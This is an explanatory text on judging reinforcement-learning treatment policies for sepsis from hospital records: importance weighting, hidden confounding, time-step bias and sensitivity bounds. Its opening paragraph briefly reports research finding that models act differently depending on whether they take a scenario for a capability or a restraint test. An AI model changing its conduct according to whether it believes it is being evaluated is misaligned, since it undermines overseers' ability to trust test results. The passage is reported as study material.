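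The signal may represent more than one thing. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that models interpret tests in different ways, that these interpretations affect behaviour differently, and that models are more likely to comply when they take a scenario for a test of capabilities. A model that thinks it must demonstrate a skill may do something it would refuse to do if it thought its restraint was being tested. Suppressing both beliefs could change behaviour in individual cases but leave the average score unchanged, so the paper recommends reporting how often each interpretation occurs instead of one overall rate of suppression.

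## Sepsis treatment policies judged from hospital records

Researchers cannot rerun a patient's treatment with one thing changed, as they can a maze or a video game. Those who design treatment policies for intensive care therefore usually rely on off-policy evaluation, using records of what doctors did and which patients survived. The main risk is value confounding.

Much of this research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often falls dangerously low. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. They vary widely in how much of each they give and when.

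### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described the best-known of these policies in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained it on records from a Boston teaching hospital, which supplied 17,083 intensive-care admissions, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other US hospitals. The records held 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and treatments. The researchers divided each record into four-hour steps covering up to 72 hours, and a clustering algorithm grouped steps with similar readings into 750 states.

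An action combines the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in a four-hour step. Fluid and vasopressor doses each have five levels, one for no treatment and four for the quartiles of the nonzero doses that doctors gave, which makes 25 possible actions. The only reward comes at the end of the record and is +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. A discount factor of 0.99 per step makes later rewards count slightly less.

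To learn the policy, Komorowski and colleagues counted how often each action in each state led to each next state. An algorithm then used this model of patients' progress to find the action with the highest expected reward in each state. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy would recommend only treatments that doctors had used. They built 500 versions from different samples and clusterings, and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit.

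On the outside hospitals' records, the median estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' decisions and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. The policy favoured less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors did. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have given them 30% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave roughly the doses the AI Clinician suggested.

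### Reweighting the doctors' patients

The value of 84.5 comes from importance weighting. This method finds patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done, and gives them more weight the less likely the doctors were to act that way. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formulas. Patient n has the weight

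wₙ = Π_t π_e(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t),

where π_e is the policy under evaluation, π_b is the doctors' behaviour policy, and the product runs over all of the patient's decisions. With Rₙ as the patient's total reward and N as the number of patients, the estimated value is

V = (1/N) Σₙ wₙRₙ.

Suppose 100 patients have low blood pressure in the morning, and doctors give 40 of them a drug. By evening, 20 of those 40 still have low pressure and 20 have recovered. Doctors repeat the drug for half of the patients with low pressure and a fifth of those who have recovered. The new policy always gives the drug in the morning and repeats it in the evening only if pressure is still low. Survival counts as 1 and death as 0.

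| Path through the day | Patients | Weight of each | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, pressure still low, drug again | 10 | 1/(0.4 × 0.5) = 5 | 6 |
| Drug, pressure recovered, no second dose | 16 | 1/(0.4 × 0.8) = 3.125 | 14 |
| Any other path | 74 | 0 | not used |

The estimate is (5 × 6 + 3.125 × 14)/100, or about 0.74. Each of the 10 patients in the top row counts as five, because doctors had a 20% chance of choosing that pair of treatments for a patient whose pressure stayed low. The other 74 patients add nothing to the sum, because their doctors departed from the policy at least once.

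The weights correct only for differences recorded in the state. Suppose doctors repeated the drug for the 10 patients who looked worst but did not record how they looked. Those 10 would do worse than the other 10 would have done on the same drug. Their 60% survival rate would then be too low an estimate for all 20, and the error could not be detected from the charts.

Long records cause a separate difficulty. If a patient's doctors made 20 decisions, and each time had a 50% chance of choosing what the policy would choose, a complete match has a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million. In a test set of 3,855 patients, one such survivor would produce an estimated value of about 27,000 on a scale that ends at 100. Gottesman and colleagues saw this happen with real sepsis records, where unweighted estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude. Most researchers therefore use the weighted version,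 which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

V = Σₙ wₙRₙ / Σₙ wₙ.

This keeps the estimate within the possible range but adds some bias. If a single patient carries nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to that patient's outcome.

Fitted Q-evaluation takes a different approach, which Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, use to predict how well their agents will perform. The analyst trains a function Q(s, a) to predict the total future reward if a patient in state s receives action a and the new policy decides everything afterwards. At each recorded step, the target for Q is

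r + γ Q(s′, π_e(s′)),

where r is the reward at that step, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next recorded state. The analyst refits Q to these targets repeatedly, then averages its predictions over patients' first states.

In the example, Q would first estimate survival at 0.6 for patients with low pressure who get a second dose and at 0.875 for recovered patients who are left alone. It would then assign the morning dose the average of the two, again about 0.74. The method can estimate the evening values from patients who received no drug in the morning, so it discards far less data than importance weighting. But it also assumes that the state contains everything that matters, and where doctors never tried the policy's action, Q's estimate is an extrapolation.

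### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy much like the AI Clinician, with 750 states and the same 25 actions, on records from the same hospital. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, were co-authors. The team held back a fifth of the records, covering 3,855 patients, for testing. On average, only 25 of those patients had a non-zero weight.

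Those 25 patients also had unusually short records, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients, because a short record has fewer steps at which the doctors and the policy can disagree. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action in each state retained only 167 patients. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a warning that a large cohort may contain an effective sample of only "a few dozen".

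Counting non-zero weights is the simplest way to calculate an effective sample size. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use a formula that also allows for unequal weights:

effective sample size = (Σₙ wₙ)² / Σₙ wₙ².

In the two-decision example, 26 patients have non-zero weights and the formula gives 24.6. If one patient's weight were a thousand times each of the other weights, the formula would give a number close to 1.

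With 25 equally weighted patients and a mortality of 20%, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 16 percentage points in each direction. Any plausible improvement in sepsis care would be too small to detect with an interval that wide.

Komorowski and colleagues knew about the problem, so they softened their policy before evaluating it. They assumed that doctors would follow its advice 99% of the time and choose another action the other 1%. No patient then has a weight of zero. But if that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, a single disagreement with the policy makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller, other things equal, so a handful of patients can still determine the result.

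The reported value of 84.5 suggests that this may have happened. Gottesman and colleagues convert between value and mortality m with the approximation

V ≈ γᵀ × 100 × (1 − 2m),

where T is the number of steps before the outcome. Records from the outside hospitals covered up to 72 hours, or 18 steps, so the final reward was discounted up to 17 times, and 0.99¹⁷ is 0.843. The hospital mortality of 16.4% then gives a value of 56.6 for the doctors, almost exactly the reported 56.9. A policy under which nobody died would have a value of 84.3. Taken literally, the AI Clinician's 84.5 therefore means that it would prevent practically every death from sepsis, unless the patients who carried the most weight had unusually short records. It is more likely that the estimate rests on a few patients who survived.

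### Little treatment for the sickest patients

Examining a policy's recommendations can reveal a fault that its score does not show. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that the policies they trained tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure. Almost all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Because the records contained many bad outcomes under aggressive treatment and hardly any outcomes under minimal treatment, the algorithm favored minimal treatment.

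Confounding and poor overlap can both make a learned policy look better than it is. Aggressive treatment looks harmful because sicker patients receive it, as in the hospital where "never treat" appeared to beat the doctors. Few severe cases go untreated, so the data offer little evidence to correct the error. The AI Clinician's minimum of five occurrences for each combination of state and action gives only weak protection. If five patients each have an even chance of dying, all five will survive one time in 32. The model has 18,750 such combinations, so some rarely used treatments will look excellent by luck.

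The same gap in the records can distort the evaluation. When Gottesman and colleagues used a weighted estimator to evaluate a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, that policy appeared to outperform every other, including the doctors'. In principle, a severely ill patient who went untreated would get a very large weight, to represent the many similar patients whom doctors treated. When the records contain no such patient, the estimator divides by the total weight of the remaining patients, most of whom were at low risk.

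Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out the same warning sign in the AI Clinician's published results. In most of its 500 versions, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions. They could not obtain the original code, so they rebuilt the method using the records of 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. Their best policy had an estimated value of about 40, compared with 15 to 20 for the doctors. Yet for one patient, whose blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period, it recommended no treatment during those hours.

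This example shows that a policy can score highly under this method while ignoring the condition that the drugs are meant to treat. It does not prove that the AI Clinician would have given the same advice, because it covers only one patient and the rebuilt policy used one-hour steps and a sicker group of patients than the original.

Importance weighting gives almost no weight to a patient who died after standard treatment if the policy would have chosen a different treatment. Jeter and colleagues argue that this lets the policy avoid difficult cases. Their criticism applies to these records, which contain too few similar patients who received the policy's treatment to make up for those given little weight. With a complete state and enough patients, importance weighting would not have this problem.

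They also blame the reward, which depends only on survival and gives no credit for restoring blood pressure. Adding such credit might have prevented the 15-hour lapse. But Gottesman and colleagues warn in their 2019 article that a policy rewarded only for blood pressure could cause lasting harm by giving too much vasopressor. Changing the reward changes the policy's objective but does not make the treated and untreated patients in the records more comparable.

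The way analysts define a patient's state can also change which treatments a policy recommends. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters and trained a policy, then repeated the process four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies chose the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to 14%. Only the clustering changed between runs, so most of these recommendations must have depended on arbitrary choices in preparing the data.

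### Survival among patients whose doses matched

The other evidence for the AI Clinician was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave about the dose it recommended, and rose as the dose given got further from the recommendation in either direction. A graph of mortality against the difference in dose is therefore U-shaped. Plotting it requires no importance weights, and it seems to show that following the policy saves lives.

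Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for their own learned policy, a policy that chose treatments at random, and one that never treated. All three curves were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable.

For the policy that never treats, the difference in dose is the dose the patient received. Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, who are more likely to die, so mortality rises with the difference. The other policies produce similar graphs because most doses in the records are small and a few are very large. Three of the four non-zero dose levels are close to zero compared with the largest doses, so most recommendations from any policy are also close to zero. The AI Clinician divided doses into quartiles in the same way, so its graph is weak evidence for its advice, even though the patients came from outside hospitals.

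### A state that already contains the treatment's effect

Another problem is that the measurements and treatments in each four-hour step come from the same period. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure plummets and then recovers after a vasopressor, all within four hours. The record for that step may show a normal average pressure alongside the vasopressor, and a learning algorithm could infer that doctors give the drug to patients who do not need it.

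```
 L  ------>  A  ------>  M  ------>  Y
(pressure   (drug)      (pressure   (survival)
 before)                 after)
   \                     /
    \                   /
     ----->  S  <------
       (step's summary)
```

The state S depends partly on M, which results from the treatment A. An analyst who compares treated and untreated patients within the same state is therefore adjusting for a consequence of treatment. This violates the adjustment formula, which requires that setting the action not change the variable being adjusted for.

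A made-up trial shows how serious the error can be. Of 200 patients with low blood pressure, a random half receive a drug. The treated and untreated groups each contain 40 mild cases, whose pressure recovers with or without the drug, 40 patients whose pressure recovers only with it, and 20 whose pressure does not recover either way. Survival is 95% in the mild cases. Among patients whose pressure recovers only with the drug, survival is 80% with it and 60% without it. Among those whose pressure does not recover either way, survival is 30%.

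| Pressure at the end of the step | Treated | Survivors | Untreated | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80 | 70 (87.5%) | 40 | 38 (95%) |
| Low | 20 | 6 (30%) | 60 | 30 (50%) |
| All | 100 | 76 (76%) | 100 | 68 (68%) |

The drug saves eight lives per hundred patients. But within each end-of-step state, untreated patients do better, so a policy learned from those states would never give the drug. Untreated patients with normal pressure were all mild cases, while treated patients with normal pressure include sicker ones whose pressure the drug restored. Treated patients whose pressure stays low all belong to the group that does not respond to the drug. Applying the adjustment formula to the end-of-step states would therefore make the drug appear to cause 12.5 extra deaths per hundred patients.

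Ordinary confounding cannot cause this fault, because the coin flip removed every common cause of treatment and survival. Defining the state using only what was known before the treatment corrects it. Measuring more variables at the end of the step or running a larger trial would not help. In a real hospital, this fault can occur alongside hidden severity, and correcting one does not correct the other.

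Frost and colleagues describe this as a risk of look-ahead bias, because a treatment affects any reading taken after it starts. They note that the recommended approach is to use measurements from the step just before the treatment.

Sun and Tang used this corrected pairing and compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the Boston records. Most earlier studies had copied the AI Clinician's four-hour steps, but policies with one- or two-hour steps performed best overall when Sun and Tang used a fixed estimate of the doctors' behaviour. The comparison still relies on importance weighting, so it too depends on complete records.

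### What the corrected pairing leaves out

Moving the treatment to the next step creates the opposite problem. A nurse might find high blood sugar at 14:10 and raise the insulin dose at 14:24, within the same four-hour step. The corrected pairing matches the insulin with the state from before 14:00, when blood sugar may have been normal. The high reading then appears to be a result of the insulin instead of the reason for it.

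In the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions, Frost and colleagues identified abnormal readings that led to a matching change of dose. When the reading was high, the median delay before the change was 14 minutes. Dividing the records into time steps reversed the apparent order of cause and effect in more than 70% of these pairs, and longer steps reversed more of them. In such cases the state lacks the reading that prompted the treatment. Because that reading also bears on what happens next, leaving it out of the state makes it a confounder, even though it was in the original record.

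To measure the effect on learned policies, Frost and colleagues ran a trial with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator they used in place of animal studies for some insulin systems. A partly trained agent acted as the clinician and adjusted insulin at irregular intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The researchers then trained three learning algorithms on the agent's records, either in their original form or divided into regular time steps, and tested the resulting policies on virtual patients not used in training.

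| Training records | Result when the policies treated new virtual patients |
|---|---|
| Original irregular timing | Best results; the two algorithms that seek better treatment clearly beat the simulated clinician |
| 10-minute steps | At most a modest improvement on the simulated clinician |
| 2-hour steps | No improvement |
| 4-hour steps | Every policy worse than the simulated clinician |

Policies trained on four-hour steps did up to 60% worse than those trained on the original records. Fitted Q-evaluation did not reveal the problem, because it learned from the same altered records. It overestimated the returns of policies trained on two-hour or four-hour steps by a factor of 1.5 to 3, but its predictions were reasonably accurate for policies trained on the original records.

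This evidence is unusually direct because the simulator provides the true value, which hospital records cannot. The simulated clinician also had no unrecorded bedside impressions, so hidden severity cannot explain the false predictions. But the experiment simulated diabetes rather than sepsis, with randomly timed decisions. Real clinicians act sooner when a patient gets worse, which could make the loss from regular time steps larger or smaller.

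### The 2025 vasopressin study

A more recent sepsis policy decides only when to add a second vasopressor. Doctors usually start with norepinephrine and may later add vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They trained it on 3,608 patients in five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

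Having only two actions and one-hour steps avoids some of the AI Clinician's difficulties. The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of the outside patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, with a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute compared with 0.37. The policy did better under importance weighting. In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors acted as the policy recommended (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

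Because the policy was tested on outside records, its success cannot come merely from memorising the California patients, and it is unlikely to be a fluke of one hospital's record-keeping. Outside data also protect against the inflated estimates that result from choosing the best of many versions on one dataset. The AI Clinician was chosen this way before its own outside test.

If doctors everywhere respond to the same unrecorded signs, testing a policy on records from other hospitals will reproduce the error rather than reveal it. Kalimouttou and colleagues had no data on the source of the infection or how quickly doctors controlled it. They also suggest that early vasopressin may reflect closer monitoring, which could itself improve survival. They list this among the ways the rule might help patients, but if attentive staff both start the drug early and catch other problems, attentiveness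 is a confounder. A computer prompt to start vasopressin would not make staff more attentive, so patients would not gain the part of the benefit that came from closer monitoring.

Unrecorded causes could also hide a benefit. Doctors often reserve vasopressin for patients who are getting worse, which would make early treatment look less effective than it is. The researchers calculate that a hidden cause could account for the whole association if it were linked to both following the rule and death, with a risk ratio of 1.46 for each.

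Their other checks give mixed support. Adding information about the hospital and intensive-care unit moved the odds ratio in the Pennsylvania hospitals to 0.87 (interval 0.75 to 1.01). Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 gave 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). The association was also no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps or when all parts of the reward had equal weight. These settings produce different policies, so some change is expected, but a doctor deciding whether to trust the advice would want it to depend less on the settings.

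The researchers also checked for bias by testing for an effect on whether deaths fell in odd or even time blocks, where there should be none. They found no significant association (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44), but a test this imprecise could miss a bias as large as the benefit they report.

The kidney result is a further reason for caution. Following the policy was associated with 53% lower odds of needing a machine to replace kidney function. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal of the study for clinicians, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths and little improvement in kidney problems. Those trials do not directly contradict the policy, because they did not test its timing. But one would expect the records to show a much larger benefit than the trials if some of it came from differences between the patients.

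### Randomised tests

No randomised trial of the learned vasopressin policy appears to have reported results by December 2026. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that such a trial should come before use at the bedside. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* announced plans for a trial of the AI Clinician in UK hospitals. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of policies learned from health records, published between 2016 and 2026. They found that only three had tested their policy prospectively in people, and none of the sepsis studies they cite is among those three.

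A related trial does address the timing of vasopressin. Veeva's trial-registry page *early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock* describes a plan to randomise 300 patients between two computer alerts, which prompt doctors to start vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reaches either 10 to 20 or 20 to 35 micrograms per minute. Find Trial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* lists a trial in Cleveland, Ohio, that appears to be the same one.

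For a patient weighing 80 kilograms, the early range is about 0.13 to 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute and the later one about 0.25 to 0.44. The learned policy's median starting dose falls in the early range and the doctors' median in the later one. The trial will therefore test the policy's main recommendation, to start sooner, but not its ability to choose the right moment for each patient. The trial is also too small to confirm the reported effect on deaths. If mortality is 40% with the later alert, an odds ratio of 0.81 would lower it to about 35%. With 150 patients in each group, the standard error of that 5-point difference is about 5.6 percentage points.

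## How strong a hidden cause must be to overturn a result

Until a randomised trial shows whether starting vasopressin early saves lives, doctors must rely on hospital records, and no analysis of those records can rule out a hidden cause. Analysts can still use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. If only an implausibly strong one could change it, the conclusion is fairly safe. Two common measures of strength, lambda (λ) and gamma (Γ), both limit how far unrecorded information can have influenced who received which treatment.

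### Lambda and the policy of never treating

Lambda belongs to the marginal sensitivity model, which Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) use in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*. Let e(x) be the share of patients with recorded characteristics x who received the treatment, and e(x, u) the share among those who also have the hidden characteristic u. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p). The model assumes that the true odds of treatment differ from the recorded odds by at most a factor of λ:

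1/λ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] / [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ λ.

If λ is 1, the hidden characteristic had no influence on treatment.

In the hospital example, treatment has no effect, but a policy of never treating appears to raise survival from 0.70 to 0.82. Doctors treated half of all patients, so the recorded odds of treatment are 1. They treated 80% of severe patients, for odds of 4, and 20% of mild ones, for odds of 1/4, so the true λ is 4. An analyst without data on severity cannot know this and has to try different values.

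To estimate survival if nobody were treated, the analyst lets each untreated patient stand for 1/(1 − e(u)) patients, which equals 1 plus the true odds of treatment. Since the recorded odds are 1, this weight lies between 1 + 1/λ and 1 + λ. Untreated patients who died make up 9% of all patients. In the worst case each of them counts 1 + λ times, so

survival under "never treat" ≥ 1 − 0.09(1 + λ).

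In the best case each counts only 1 + 1/λ times, which gives the upper limit.

| λ | Largest share treated in any hidden group | Lowest possible survival | Highest possible survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.775 | 0.85 |
| 2.33 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.41 | 0.91 |

The policy's apparent advantage over the doctors is no longer certain once λ reaches about 2.33. An analyst who assumed λ was at most 2 would have calculated a minimum survival of 0.73 and wrongly endorsed the policy.

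The data and the assumptions narrow the answer to a range but not to a single value, which statisticians call partial identification. The range for λ = 4 includes 0.82, 0.70 and 0.625, the values for the three hospitals that would all have produced these same records.

The worst-case survival of 0.55 is lower than the example's true survival of 0.70 because Lambda limits how closely the hidden cause is tied to treatment, but not how closely it is tied to death. Survival would be 0.55 in a hospital where 450 of every 1,000 patients would certainly die without treatment, the other 550 would certainly live, and doctors treat 80% of the 450. In the example, severity predicts death much less reliably.

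With no limit on λ, the formula above no longer applies, and the lowest possible survival is 41%, the share of patients who went untreated and lived. Such bounds can never show that a new policy beats the recorded decisions, because the worst case assumes the worst outcome for every patient whose treatment would change.

### Gamma in simulated sepsis and autism care

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) uses gamma, the largest factor by which the odds of choosing one action over another can differ between two patients with the same recorded history but different hidden characteristics. In the hospital above, gamma is 4 divided by 1/4, or 16. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, notes that gamma grows roughly as the square of lambda, so a gamma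 of 5 is a weaker influence than it may sound.

The value of Γ at which a conclusion fails also depends on how carefully the analyst calculates the worst case. The crudest method divides every good outcome by Γ. For "never treat", this gives a survival rate of 0.82/Γ, which falls below 0.70 at a Γ of only 1.17. But no hidden cause could produce that result, because the method counts every survivor less without counting anyone else more. Namkoong and colleagues require the weights to average 1, and the advantage of "never treat" then lasts until Γ is about 3.30.

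They tested their method on simulated sepsis patients, with up to five treatment decisions each. Two policies differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. The researchers confounded that first decision to represent conditions missing from the records, such as undiagnosed heart failure, which can delay a sepsis diagnosis. They assumed that doctors made all later decisions from recorded measurements.

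In one test the true Γ was 5, meaning doctors gave antibiotics to 69% of patients with one value of the hidden variable and 31% of those with the other. Giving antibiotics was in fact better, and the method could confirm this for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. The cruder bound could confirm it only up to 1.75, far below the true value. Both figures apply to a single confounded decision.

The second test used a simulator based on a real trial of communication therapy for minimally verbal children with autism. One plan began with a therapist and added a speech-generating device after 12 weeks for children who responded slowly. The other used the device throughout. The researchers assumed that devices were scarce and that clinicians gave them to the children who seemed most likely to benefit, without recording that judgment.

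When the true Γ was 2, standard evaluation ranked the therapist-first plan higher, although it was worse. The worst-case bound at Γ = 2 showed that hidden selection could account for all of the plan's apparent advantage. In the earlier version of the paper, Namkoong and colleagues (2019) also changed the simulator so that the therapist-first plan was better, and its advantage then held under the bound up to Γ = 4.2. In a simulation with no confounding, the advantage held up to Γ = 2.78, compared with 1.32 under the cruder bound.

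The method therefore rejected a false conclusion and kept two true ones. In each case, however, the researchers chose which decision was confounded. With real records, an analyst would have to justify both that choice and a value of Γ.

### When every decision is confounded

Small hidden influences can add up to a very large bias over a sequence of decisions. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which the actions have no effect. In medical terms, suppose a hidden coin flip determines whether a patient survives. At each decision, doctors give treatment with probability √Γ/(1 + √Γ) if the patient will survive, and with probability 1/(1 + √Γ) otherwise. If Γ is 2, these probabilities are 59% and 41%.

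To evaluate a policy of always treating, importance weighting uses the patients whom doctors treated every time. Each further decision multiplies the ratio of survivors to deaths in this group by √Γ, so after T decisions the estimated survival is

Γ^(T/2) / (1 + Γ^(T/2)).

| Number of decisions | Estimated survival, always treat | Estimated survival, never treat | True survival under either |
|---|---|---|---|
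| 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.50 |

The AI Clinician's longest records have eighteen four-hour steps. The estimated probability of survival cannot exceed 1, but the odds it implies grow exponentially with the number of steps. Even unlimited records would not help, because they would look the same if each treatment really doubled a patient's odds of survival.

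Namkoong and colleagues have no practical way to calculate bounds when several decisions are confounded, because the unknown weights multiply together and the optimisation problem loses the convexity that made it solvable. They therefore describe their single-decision test as necessary but not sufficient. A conclusion that fails it would also fail if more decisions were confounded, but one that passes might still be wrong.

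Bruns-Smith developed a method for hidden causes that arise afresh at each decision, such as independent quarterly oil-price shocks that a central bank responds to. The analyst works backwards through the decisions, taking the worst case at each one. Bruns-Smith tested this on four small confounded problems with 4 to 20 decisions. The new policy's guaranteed advantage over the recorded one disappeared at a λ of 6 in one problem and below 3 in the others. A second method, which models how each situation leads to the next and can also limit the hidden cause's effect on that process, did better. In two of the problems, the advantage held at every setting tested, up to a λ of 10.

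In medicine, hidden causes such as poverty or an undocumented chronic illness usually persist from one decision to the next, so this approach does not apply. Namkoong and colleagues' bound allows for persistence but is much looser. In one of the test problems, the recorded policy scored −18.2, and the new policy would score −15.7 if there were no confounding. With only the first decision confounded, their bound gave a worst case of −64.5, compared with −16.0 for Bruns-Smith's. Much of the difference comes from Bruns-Smith's assumption that the hidden cause does not persist, so the comparison does not show that Bruns-Smith's bound would be safe to use on patients.

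### Instruments and proxies

Some additional variables, such as instruments, can narrow the range to a single answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* defines an instrument as a variable that changes treatment without directly changing the outcome.

Suppose the hospital prints a reminder to consider treatment on a random half of its charts. Doctors treat 60% of patients with the reminder and 40% of those without it. Since treatment has no effect, survival is 0.70 in both halves. Without knowing anything about severity, the analyst can divide the difference in survival, 0, by the difference in the share treated, 0.20, and get the correct effect of 0.

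The key assumption is that the reminder affects survival only through treatment. This assumption would fail if the reminder also led nurses to check on patients more often. The calculation also assumes that the reminder never discourages a doctor from treating, and it gives the effect only for patients whose treatment the reminder changed. Jin and colleagues point out that nobody can identify such people in advance in a new population, which makes the result hard to turn into a policy. Judges who differ in leniency can also serve as an instrument, if courts assign cases to them at random.

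Proxies are recorded variables that partly reflect the hidden cause. Suppose a blood test is abnormal in 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones. If we use the test in place of severity in the adjustment formula, the estimated survival under "never treat" is about 0.76. That is closer to the true 0.70 than the original estimate of 0.82, but still too high because the test misclassifies some patients.

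A second proxy can remove the remaining error. Suppose ambulance crews note that a patient "looks ill" for 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. The expected counts among the 500 untreated patients are:

| Crew's note | Patients | Abnormal test | Normal test | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Looks ill" | 160 | 80 | 80 | 112 |
| No such note | 340 | 50 | 290 | 298 |

The analyst looks for two scores, a for an abnormal test and b for a normal one, that reproduce the number of survivors in both rows:

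80a + 80b = 112

50a + 290b = 298.

The solution is a = 0.45 and b = 0.95. Half of the 1,000 patients have an abnormal test, so these scores give the correct survival under "never treat", 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.70. Among untreated patients, the actual survival rates for the two test results are 0.62 and 0.89. The scores are further apart than these rates by just enough to make up for the test's mistakes.

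This works only if severity accounts for every connection between the proxies and the other variables. Among equally ill patients, the crew's note must carry no further information about survival or the blood test, and the test result must be unrelated to whether doctors treat. If doctors saw the test and acted on it, the answer could be wrong. Both proxies must also vary with severity, or the two equations would not determine a and b.

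In an October 2026 paper, Liao and colleagues call such a set of scores a bridge function and extend the approach to cases where no single dataset is sufficient. They combine instruments and proxies from several sources, which may differ from the place where the policy will be used. In their simplest setting, the learned policy's shortfall from the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of records, so four times as many records would halve it. This guarantee depends on correctly specifying which causal mechanisms the sources share, and the data alone cannot fully confirm that.

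### Learning a policy from confounded records

Developers can build the worst case into training instead of testing a finished policy against it. Jin and colleagues do this with lambda, using two rules. The more cautious rule recommends treatment only if the worst plausible result with treatment is better than the best plausible result without it. The other compares the worst plausible results with and without treatment.

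In a simulation with a true λ of 4.48, a standard method that ignored confounding assigned treatment to 95% of people. Both new rules assigned it to fewer people as the assumed λ rose. The cautious rule produced the best average outcome when λ was set to about 2.7, well below the true value. The actual confounding was less harmful than the worst case, so guarding fully against that case meant withholding treatment from people who would have benefited.

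They also applied the rules to Head Start, a preschool programme for poor children in the United States. The standard method would have enrolled nobody, while their method gave priority to children with lower family incomes and less-educated mothers. The assumption about hidden causes clearly affects who is enrolled, but without a trial comparing the two policies, this difference does not show which one is better.

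Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set no limit on how strong the hidden cause could be. They recorded a strong agent playing 12 Atari games, then hid parts of the screen from the agents that learned from the recordings. In Pong, they hid the opponent. The strong agent tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so central shots look better in the masked recordings than they are.

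Causal DQN changes how DQN learns from each recorded step. For the action the expert took, the target is still the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For every other action, the target is the lowest possible reward plus the discounted value of the worst next state.

| Trained for 1 million steps | Pong | Boxing | Average over 12 games (random play = 0, expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
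| Causal DQN, masked recordings | 21.0 | 71.5 | 1.04 |
| DQN, masked recordings | −20.8 | −9.8 | 0.10 |
| DQN playing the masked game itself | −20.8 | −0.6 | 0.13 |

Causal DQN outscored the expert in 7 of the 12 games. Its worst-case calculation could not have guaranteed this, because it assumes that every departure from the expert's choices turns out badly.

The scores are impressive, but they are less convincing as evidence that the method overcame confounding. Even when nothing is hidden, DQN tends to overestimate actions that are rare in the recordings, and Causal DQN penalises those actions. Training both methods on unmasked recordings would show how much of the gap is due to confounding, and adding an agent that imitates the expert would test whether staying close to the expert's choices is enough to score well. Li and colleagues also report that a DQN playing the masked games itself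 usually begins to improve after about 3 million steps, so slow learning explains part of its deficit.

In another October 2026 paper, *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues study an easier problem, in which the confounder is in the historical records but the finished policy cannot use it, perhaps because the law forbids basing decisions on it. Developers often respond by deleting the variable from the training data, which creates hidden confounding. Kim and colleagues instead use the variable to estimate how past decision-makers behaved and withhold it only from the new policy. In simulations with five decisions, deleting the variable led to worse policies and to confidence intervals that usually missed the policy's true value when confounding was strong.

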